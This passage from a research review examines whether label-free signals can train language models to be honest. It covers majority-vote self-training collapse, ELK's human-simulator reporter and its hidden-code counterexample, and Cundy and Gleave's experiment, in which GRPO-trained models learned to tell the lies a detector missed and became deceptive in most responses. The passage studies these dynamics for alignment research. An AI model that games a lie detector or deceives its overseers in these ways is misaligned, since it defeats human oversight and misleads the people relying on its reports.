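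Without comparisons, the theory's upper limit on the gain is zero, because the theory assumes that all information about quality comes from comparisons. A label-free signal can exceed this limit only if the language model already contains information about which answers are true. In that case, the theory gives no way to set K, because K depends on M and there is no M.

### Many ways to be perfectly consistent

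Another problem is that many different sets of answers can get the top consistency score. The first CCS theorem established this for probes, and it is also true for repeated answers. A model that answers each of 100 yes/no questions the same way every time has perfect agreement, whatever its answers are. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets of answers, about 10³⁰, and only one is entirely correct. Rules that link related questions exclude many of the incorrect sets, but not those whose answers are consistent with each other.

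Which of these sets training reaches depends on where the model starts and what it learns most easily. Methods that maximise coherence choose between the sets using the model's own probabilities, which needn't favour the most widely held answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair of answers, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the other four pairs, even though 70% of people use it on neither.

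Many real errors already have high consistency scores. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested models from two frontier families on four sets of financial questions. 60% of the wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model's answers were all the same. By those figures, a reward for agreement could not correct almost half of all the errors, because the answers already agreed completely.

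The score also doesn't show when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall only because they had the gold model. In Qiu and colleagues' search on school maths, described above with ICM, accuracy peaked at round 20 of 40 on average. The standard error they report over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 16 rounds, so some runs must have peaked near the start and others near the end. Some of that spread is noise from small question sets, but a rule such as "stop at round 20" would have missed many of the peaks. Qiu and colleagues made the search more stable by drawing half of each answer's sampling probability from the model's initial state, a method similar to the KL penalty that takes little compute.

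### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

Many of the wrong but consistent answers would be easy to spot. Answers that people themselves would believe are the hardest to rule out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this case through a story about an AI that guards a diamond.

Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. But the forecast can look fine even if the plan lets a robber take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

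People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when a trick is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the reporter matters most. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

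The reporter's training uses labels, but Christiano and colleagues also consider adding a label-free check. Given two nearly identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with invisible tampering, the human simulator reports only the visible tampering, so penalising inconsistent answers across similar situations might expose it. Their counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, because people usually can't determine the truth from consistency alone and need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose between coherent stories. The strategy might still take more computation than honest translation, and they call their case against this remedy "very far from watertight".

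Simple signals are easier to satisfy. Levinstein and Herrmann's example of a CCS probe that tracks "most people believe it" is a simple version of the human simulator, and it passes the consistency check without any extra computation to make its answers look consistent.

The table gives other remedies, including some from a contest that drew 197 proposals, which the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes.

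| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have people plan the tampering and then label it | They know of tricks that a viewer would miss | A simulator of a more thorough viewer, who still misses tricks beyond human understanding |
| Penalise complexity | A few translations are simpler than a whole model of human reasoning | A predictor so large that translating it is the more complex task |
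| Penalise computation | The predictor has already worked out what happened | Training cases in which human reasoning is cheap to simulate |
| Penalise reliance on late steps of the prediction | The diamond's fate comes before its picture | A robber who disables the camera first, so that what viewers will believe is settled before the theft |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | A reporter that hides a code in arbitrary details of its answers |
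| Require similar answers for similar internal states | The simulator's answer flips when a trick becomes just too fast to see | A predictor that stores sentences, where adding "not" is a small change |

These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one possible case that defeats it, however unlikely, which makes sense if the goal is a method that works on any future system. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

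### Can unlabelled data reveal falsehood?

Some limits on graders' accuracy follow from logic alone. If two graders disagree on 40 of 100 yes/no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 80% accurate. But even if they agree on all 100, they may both be wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses disagreement to trigger alarms about graders, but acknowledges that logical consistency can't reveal an unknown answer key.

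*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) considers a detector that receives an endless list of true statements, with none left out, and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model produces falsehoods. The paper proves that success is possible only when the detector could also use the list to identify the true set of statements from a collection of candidate sets. Earlier work had shown that identifying the true set is impossible for most such collections.

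Suppose the statements are numbers, and the true ones are either all numbers or all those up to some unknown limit. The model produces every number. A detector that has seen true numbers only up to 50 can't tell whether 51 is false or just hasn't come up yet. One number marked "false" would show that there is a limit, and Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible for every countable collection when the list includes both true and false labels. For some collections, detection is easy even without false examples. If the true numbers are the multiples of an unknown number, that number will eventually appear as the smallest on the list, although Karbasi and colleagues present this as a case where detection fails.

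The theorem is also less limiting when statements have negations. If the list eventually includes either "X" or "not X" for every X, each true negation identifies a falsehood, and the detector has all the labels it needs. But a label-free method doesn't get a list of truths, so this exception helps it little.

The stronger reply is that honesty differs from truth. Two worlds could contain identical language models, with one of the model's beliefs true in the first world and false in the second. Any score computed from the model alone would be the same in both worlds, so it can't guarantee accuracy. But the model's beliefs would also be the same, so this argument doesn't rule out a label-free test of honesty.

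A developer would still have to identify which internal feature represents belief. If a model has only ever said what it believes, a probe trained on its answers could be tracking either its beliefs or what it is about to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fixes a problem of this kind in a simple game about a secret bit by adding labelled deceptive examples to the probe's training data. It offers no way to identify a truth probe without such examples, and a developer whose model has never been caught lying may not have any.

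### When optimisation helps

Optimising an imperfect signal can still work. Suppose a signal judges 80% of answers correctly and its errors are random. A true answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a false one 0.2, so over many examples the model gets the most reward by answering truthfully. Now suppose the signal is always right except on questions about drug doses, which make up 20% of the total, where it always prefers the false answer. Its accuracy is still 80%, but the model now gets the most reward by answering every dose question falsely. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the model can learn to predict the signal's errors, and a single accuracy figure from before training doesn't show whether it can. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers is different, because it favours false answers that the signal happened to score highly, even when nobody could have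 predicted those errors.

Limiting optimisation also helps, since the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments rise before they fall. A small labelled test set would reveal the turning point. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, small enough to detect a large drop. This method uses labels only to decide when to stop, but it works only on questions that people can answer, and accuracy could fall first on the others. Gao and colleagues also calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, replacing the reward model with a fresh one k times during training would add βd log k to the final gold score. Their calculation relies on new human labels at each stage. Refitting a label-free probe would avoid the need for those labels, but the new probe might track a different feature.

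Honesty may also be easier to learn than gaming. Christiano and colleagues see some hope here because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, whereas a reporter that invents a consistent story has to do extra work. This advantage should be larger when the checks cover many related questions, and small or absent when each check covers only one. But Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the number of unlabelled questions should be comparable to the number of relevant labelled examples the model has effectively learned from, because too many unlabelled questions could outweigh what it learned from those examples.

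## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A majority-vote reward, which a model earns by giving its own most common answer, tests the theory directly. Several groups have trained language models on this reward and tracked their accuracy with an answer key that the training did not use. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes as fast as when the model trains on the right answers. With longer training, accuracy often collapses while the reward approaches its maximum. These experiments use maths and science questions, and they measure whether answers are right, not whether the model is lying.

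### Sample, vote, reward

The method needs only a list of questions. For each question, the model writes several responses, and a program extracts the final answers and counts them. Every response with the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the next round of votes comes from the updated model.

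*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, it took a vote over 64 responses and used 32 of them in the update. The table shows the accuracy of single responses before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
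| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Votes help even a model that gets only 13% of the questions right, partly because a wrong vote can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten responses contain three 5s, one 7 and six other numbers. The vote wrongly picks 5, but the six other wrong responses correctly get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct. However, the update favours 5 over 7 on this question.

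The trained models were also more accurate than the original model's majority votes, which could not happen if training had only taught them to give the old majority answer every time.

Not every model gains in this way. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found lasting improvement from majority votes only in a model with extra pretraining on maths. They also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones. Part of the early gain may therefore come from something other than the votes, such as learning to present answers in the expected format.

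### The collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems. Its accuracy on separate competition questions peaked at about double that of the original model. Training on two of the sets produced the same peak accuracy as training with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with the answer key kept improving. Accuracy collapsed in a similar way after more than two passes through one of the easier sets.

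The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal under a majority-vote reward.

Rahman and colleagues found a more orderly version in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions. On a question about preparing a sugar solution with 100 g of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g of sugar in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. On another, about the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, its reasoning contained the right formula, but it again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every other response to the same question also ended in 0. Under GRPO, when all responses to a question earn equal rewards, they contribute nothing to the update,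 so the voting reward could not move the model away from 0.

Other label-free rewards fail differently. He et al. compared five of them on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers the total probability. Rewarding low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The model degraded more slowly with majority voting and with a reward for its certainty, although training with certainty rewards collapsed in every setting Rahman et al. tried. He et al. also varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and training with the most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

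### One question and three samples

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what a majority-vote reward does on average to a question with two possible answers. Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes", and describe its preference by the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a rewarded "yes" pushes the log-odds up by 1 − p and a rewarded "no" pushes them down by p. The update averages over the samples, and an unrewarded sample counts as zero. With three samples there are four cases:

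| Samples | Probability | Average push |
|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One "yes", two "no" | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three "no" | (1 − p)³ | −p |

The expected push, or drift, is the sum of each push times its probability. The two middle rows contribute 2p²(1 − p)² and −2p²(1 − p)², which cancel. The outer rows leave p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³, which simplifies to

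F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 the drift is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. If "yes" is right, training therefore makes a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time more accurate and one that does so 40% of the time less accurate. With an answer key, the drift would be p(1 − p), or +0.24 in both cases, so the vote gives a much weaker training signal even when it is right. GRPO gives the same drift multiplied by √2.

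A KL penalty limits how far this process goes but doesn't change its direction. Under a formula that He and colleagues use, the best policy for a fixed majority answer multiplies that answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a probability of 60% would rise to about 80%. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001, which makes the multiplier e^1000 and allows the model to become virtually certain of the answer.

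He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. They also trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, though with an entropy reward instead of votes. On 22 of them, the model just became more confident in its first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Taking more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two errors: a small sample may miss the answer the model favours overall, and the favoured answer may itself be wrong. If a model gives the right one of two answers 60% of the time, a vote of three is right 65% of the time and a vote of 15 is right 79% of the time. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time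 and a vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that an error in the favoured answer generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method addresses only the sampling error, by updating the model more cautiously where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest existing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

This explains how a model becomes certain of wrong answers, but not why it would give the same answer to unrelated questions, such as one about sugar and one about a wheel.

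### The number of questions matters

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Performance stayed stable on subsets of 32 or 128 problems. On subsets of 512 or more, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The contrast between 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeats.

Training for 600 steps covers a set of 32 problems 600 times but a set of 16,384 only about once, so repetition can't be the cause. He and colleagues suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces changes to its general behaviour. In support, they found a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

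The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one small model and one collection of problems. Zuo and colleagues saw large gains from training on the 500 problems of MATH-500, and Rahman and colleagues' maths-specialised model also remained stable when trained on 1,024 maths problems. Any theory of the boundary therefore has to explain why it depends on the model.

### Why questions collapse together

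Ding attributes the collapse to parameters that many questions share. In this model, each question's log-odds are the sum of a part of its own and a shared part:

log-odds of question i = uᵢ + L × v

uᵢ belongs to one question, v is shared by all of them, and L is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Training changes v at every step but changes uᵢ only when question i comes up, which happens less often in a larger set.

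Suppose the model leans towards "yes" on half the questions (p = 0.6) and towards "no" on the other half (p = 0.4). The drifts of +0.048 and −0.048 cancel, so v doesn't change. If chance then raises p by 0.02 on every question, the drifts become about +0.057 and −0.039. They no longer cancel, so v moves further towards "yes".

The effect reverses when the model is confident. If a shift moves p from 0.9 to 0.91 on half the questions and from 0.1 to 0.11 on the rest, the drifts become about +0.067 and −0.076, which together push v back. The effect reverses at p = 0.79 and p = 0.21, where the drift reaches its maximum size, F* = 0.096.

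Whether a collapse happens depends on a race. Training slowly makes the model surer of its separate answers, which takes the questions out of the unstable range. Until then, a shared shift keeps growing. With more questions, the separate answers take longer to settle and the shift has more time to grow. Ding calculates that collapse starts at about

N_c = ln(1/d) / (L² ln[F*/F(a)])

questions, where d is the initial noise, meaning the size of the chance shift that starts the process, and a is the initial confidence, measured as the distance of the log-odds from zero. With a = 0.5, the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time and F(a) is 0.058, so F*/F(a) is 1.67. If L is 0.1, every hundred questions multiply the shift by 1.67. It then takes about 900 questions to multiply a shift of d = 0.01 by a hundred, which is roughly enough to flip the questions on the losing side.

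Ding tested this in simulations where the majority was initially right on 80% of the questions. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%, because all the questions ended up with the same answer. With L = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the critical number was about 536 questions instead of the 900 given by the formula. The formula omits a constant that would lower 900 to about 700, and noise in the simulation, equivalent to a d of about 0.02, accounts for most of the remaining gap.

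The turning point of 536 questions depends on Ding's choice of L = 0.1, so its closeness to the 512 problems in the language-model experiment means little. Lowering L from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the turning point from 60 questions to 5,750. Raising the initial confidence from 0.15 to 1.1 raised it from 189 to 8,740. When all the questions started beyond the unstable range, no answer flipped, even with 16,384 questions and longer training.

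The dependence on confidence fits He and colleagues' results with language models. The base versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed within about 40 and 200 steps, respectively. Fine-tuned versions, which started out less uncertain, lasted longer, and the fine-tuned Qwen model did not collapse at all during the experiment. The effect of sample count is harder to reconcile, because voting over more samples raised the critical number of questions in the simulations, while sampling 32 responses instead of 8 made the language models collapse in fewer steps. These are different measures, so the results may not conflict, but the difference remains unexplained.

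Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks were 82% to 92% accurate, and they then continued training on majority votes alone. One ordinary network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Another design always reversed its answer when the two halves of the input were swapped, so training could not push all its answers in the same direction. It collapsed in none of 168 runs, but in 335 of 336 when Ding added back a strong shared bias. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse, at least in these networks.

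Predicting which runs would collapse was less successful. The best predictor, calculated from the network before training, was right in 71% of settings, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. It ranked the runs well by risk (AUROC 0.87) but underestimated how often they collapsed. One confident network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift. The theory assumes that how strongly the problems affect one another stays fixed. Training quickly changed this in some networks, but that does not explain all the prediction errors. Ding did not test a pretrained language model or measure L in one, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the language-model results.

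### How wrong votes can still teach

In the simplest version of Ding's model, questions affect one another only through the shared part, which pushes them all towards the same answer. In real language models, training on some questions can improve performance on others that have different answers. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which nearly all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Majority-vote training on these problems made the model settle on the wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate maths tests rose.

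*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at whole batches of questions. Each update sums the contributions from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question, and the damage depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes reinforce one another.

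Errors in unrelated directions mostly cancel. The sum of a hundred such errors of equal size is only about ten times as long as one error, because the length grows with the square root of the number. A hundred equal contributions in the same direction add up to a hundred times the length of one. Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that majority votes and an answer key would produce from the same responses. The answer key's contributions shared a direction, while the errors of the votes were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in all five models tested.

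The table compares several rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. An alignment of 1 means the average update points in the same direction as the answer key's average update, 0 means the two are unrelated, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. Sampling error can put an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Alignment with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
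| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with more errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote for the answer the model is most certain of | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

The first two rows have the same error rate but very different effects. Wilson and colleagues made the errors depend on length by reversing the rewards of the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, so the errors favoured the same kind of response on every question. These measurements show that the earlier point about predictable errors holds in a language model.

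Training on correct majority votes for some questions can also correct wrong ones on others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard maths problems from outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as fresh samples from the original model would have corrected by chance. Only about three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. These corrections explain how a model can become more accurate than its own original majority votes.

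This result may not extend to long training. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for far fewer steps than the collapse on DAPO took. Training with the answer key also raised the accuracy of majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with votes raised it only to 77.2%. The errors of the votes tended slightly to point in the same direction from step to step, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would.

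The comparison of updates also leaves out questions on which the answer key gives every response the same reward (92 of 256 in one batch). If every response to a question is wrong, the key produces no update, but a vote can still reward one of the wrong answers. Votes are least trustworthy on questions where every response is wrong, and there will be many of these when a model works near the limit of its knowledge.

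The two theories fit together reasonably well, because errors can cancel for the first few dozen steps while a small component they share grows until it dominates. The theories are harder to reconcile on repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when a model revisits the same questions until errors accumulate, but the runs with 32 problems revisited each problem hundreds of times and stayed stable. Perhaps the errors did accumulate, but only on those 32 problems.

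### Attempts to prevent collapse

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, and Shafayat et al. recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop. He et al. propose counting the steps until reward accuracy falls below 1%, as a measure of how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. They say the measure needs no labels, but calculating reward accuracy requires the answer key.

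A developer can watch for some warning signs without labels, such as a jump in KL divergence or identical answers to unrelated questions. A reward near its maximum is not enough to show that training has gone wrong, because the stable run with 32 problems reached that too. None of these signs would reveal a model that had become certain of a different wrong answer to each question.

Co-rewarding adds a second wording of each question. As He and colleagues describe it, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. An answer that depends on how the question happens to be worded is likely to earn only one point. This may delay the collapse, but a model that answers 0 to everything still earns both points, and so does a model with a misconception that doesn't depend on the wording.

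*TTRL* rewards the majority answer even when the majority is narrow. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, and also marking some answers as wrong so that the model rules them out. This should reduce the damage from weak majorities, but not from errors that the model repeats every time. The studies of self-consistent errors found that these make up a large share of the mistakes in some models.

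Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model delivered far less of the useful update than the current model's votes did, although they were nearly as accurate. Keeping the voter fixed might still seem safer, since its votes can't collapse along with the model.

Ding tried adding a bonus for variety across questions, which penalises a model for giving the same answer to all of them. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 Transformer runs ended with the model giving every question the same answer, compared with seven of eight without it. Accuracy still fell to the level of guessing, and the networks gave a balanced mixture of confident answers that followed some pattern unrelated to the task.

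Preparing the model beforehand works better. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B on worked solutions with full reasoning before training it with majority voting. The model then improved under majority voting, which it had not done after fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning. Extra pretraining on maths text increased the gain. But they kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so this method still needs labels at an earlier stage.

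Another approach is to have the model check answers instead of counting them. A study by He and colleagues tested this on puzzles where the model must find a sum that reaches a target number. After about 200 steps, the policy began to exploit the checks and their accuracy dipped, but it then recovered, and performance on the puzzles kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's score rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The approach suits these puzzles because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. It is less useful for questions such as whether an essay misleads its readers.

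### Wrong answers and dishonest ones

None of these experiments shows a model learning to lie. The response about sugar comes closest, because its reasoning reaches the right amount but its final answer contradicts that reasoning. Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge how well each response's reasoning supported its final answer, but a poor match can come from memorised answers as easily as from deception.

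A belief test like the one in MASK would probably not count the answer about sugar as a lie, because the collapsed model would also answer 0 to a neutral question. A probe might do better if the activations still represented 68.4 g as true, and the collapsed models would be good ones to test this on.

The drift formula doesn't depend on why a model prefers an answer, so the same dynamics should apply to honesty. Suppose a model has left a bug in its code and, when asked about it, admits the bug in 40% of its responses and denies it in 60%. A majority-vote reward would push it towards denying the bug every time. If it admitted the bug in 60% of responses, the same reward would make it reliably honest on that question.

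Errors may cancel out less in dishonest answers than in maths. Slips in different calculations have little in common, whereas denying a bug, hiding a missed deadline and overstating a test result all make the model look better. If such answers share a direction in the model's parameters, their errors would add up, as the errors that depended on length did. Wilson and colleagues measured only maths, but their method could be used to test this prediction.

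When the reward is a vote, the votes come from the model under training, so the target changes as the model does and agreement can reinforce itself. A developer can avoid this feedback by using a frozen truth probe as the reward instead, but the model can still learn to produce whatever the probe scores highly.

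## Does training with a lie detector produce honesty or evasion?

The best evidence on training with an internal detector comes from labelled probes. Researchers fitted these probes on responses marked as truthful or deceptive, and used more marked responses to set their sensitivity. Label-free probes can't use marked responses for either step, and they have generally been less accurate. A label-free detector would therefore probably fail in training wherever a labelled one does, and it might fail even where a labelled one works.

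In the main experiment, Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to choose which responses an expert would check, but did not use its score as the reward. They call this arrangement SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). Depending on the settings, it produced models that lied in 8% of their responses or in 93%.

### Cheap labellers and expensive ones

The experiment uses DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations that Cundy and Gleave generated with GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. Each conversation gives an AI assistant some background facts, including one that it has a reason to hide, and comes with one response that reveals that fact and one that hides it. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. A response counts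 as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it. Because the model is given those facts, a false answer is less likely to be an honest mistake than it would be on a trivia question.

Two kinds of labeller then compare the responses. Cheap labellers prefer a lie if they don't know it is one, while expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth. A probe fitted on 5% of the data scores every response, and the ones it flags go to an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of labeller with the rewards described earlier: 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it catches. The probability that a labeller chooses response A over response B is

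P(A over B) = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

A missed lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a caught lie beats it 12% of the time. The 2025 paper prints 5% for a caught lie, but its formula gives 5% only when a caught lie is compared with a missed one. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a post about the study by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives 88% as the rate at which the truth beats a caught lie, which agrees with 12%.

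Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on the chosen responses to get a reference model, then trained it further with either GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, they trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices and used it to score the policy's responses. For DPO, they trained directly on the labelled pairs. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgments matched those of human judges in 91 of 100 cases.

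A developer might want such a scheme because experts are expensive. Suppose a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies, and a probe fitted on 300 of them catches 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%. Finding the 300 lies and checking everything the probe flags takes about 18,000 expert labels. Checking 18,000 random responses instead would catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, which is higher than the reward for the truth. With the probe, the average reward for a lie is −0.4. This assumes the model doesn't learn which lies the probe misses.

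### Learning which lies get through

If a model's lies get caught at the detector's usual rate, then

average reward for lying = 2 − 3 × true positive rate

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying has a lower expected reward than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. If models could only lie indiscriminately, a mediocre detector would be enough to make them honest.

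In practice the detector had to be much better. Under GRPO, more than 85% of responses were deceptive once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Elsewhere the paper puts the turning point nearer 70% or 60%. The table shows some individual results, where the KL coefficient, β, is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Method | Lies the detector catches | KL coefficient | Deceptive responses after training |
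|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | near 0 | up to 95% |
| GRPO | about 68% | 0.5 | about 25% |
| DPO | 82% | standard | 15% |

With the 57% detector, an average lie earned only 0.29, and by the formula above the labellers preferred the truthful response in about 62% of pairs. The model still lied 93% of the time. It must have gamed the detector by learning to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, because the labellers' preferences favoured the truth overall. Cundy and Gleave confirm that almost all its lies got past the detector used in training.

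The reward model has to learn from examples how missed lies differ from caught ones, and a more sensitive detector leaves fewer missed lies to learn from. Among the 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 57% of lies misses about 25,000, and one that catches 95% misses about 2,900. When Cundy and Gleave trained a stronger reward model on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' choices, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies to keep the policy honest, up from about 60%. Larger developers' reward models are also likely to be better at distinguishing missed lies from caught ones, so those developers may need more sensitive detectors.

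The reward model may be only part of the explanation. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, but deception rose from about 25% to 90%. Perhaps reinforcement learning amplifies a small advantage, since each update makes successful lies more common in the next round of samples.

### Why exploration matters

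DPO used the same labelled pairs as GRPO and produced far fewer lies. Its deception rate stayed under 25% at true positive rates Cundy and Gleave consider realistic, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it never exceeded 65% even with the weakest detectors. The rate rose gradually as the detector got worse.

The likely reason is that GRPO explores and DPO doesn't. Under GRPO, the policy generated eight responses to each question, and the reward model scored them all. Suppose a model lies in 20% of its responses. If the detector misses 30% of those lies, about 39% of the groups of eight will contain at least one missed lie, compared with about 8% if it misses only 5%. When the reward model scores a missed lie highly, the update makes that response more likely, and the next groups will contain more like it.

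DPO gets a single pair of responses per question, both written in advance by other models. It is hard to tell from one pair whether the labeller chose the lie because of its phrasing, its topic or chance. But DPO can learn how often labellers prefer lies overall, and its deception rate roughly followed that frequency. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the labellers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its responses.

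Methods that sample from the model usually give better results on other measures, so developers will be reluctant to give them up for this advantage. DolusChat doesn't measure whether a response is useful, so it can't be used to estimate how much performance they would lose.

### What the KL penalty does

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, whether GRPO produced an honest model depended largely on the KL penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, from near zero to 0.5 cut deception from as much as 95% to about 25%, as the table shows. When the penalty was extremely weak, the model used the same template for nearly every answer and changed only the details.

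The formula from the majority-vote section for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why β has such a large effect. A missed lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a missed lie over the truth by e^(1/β). Suppose the reference model tells missed lies 5% of the time and the truth 95% of the time. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4 and missed lies rise to 28% of responses. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and almost every response is a missed lie. These figures are rough because the real rewards came from a learned model, but they are close to what Cundy and Gleave observed.

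The same formula also predicts almost universal lying with a 95% detector and β at 0.1, but the model lied in only 8% of responses. So honesty wasn't the policy that earned the most reward, even with a good detector. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model was trained on too few missed lies to learn to reward them, which fits their finding that β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. This honesty could disappear if the reward model improved. The KL penalty doesn't depend on this flaw in the reward model, but it limits everything else the model can learn, and Cundy and Gleave point out that training for reasoning models uses increasingly small values of β.

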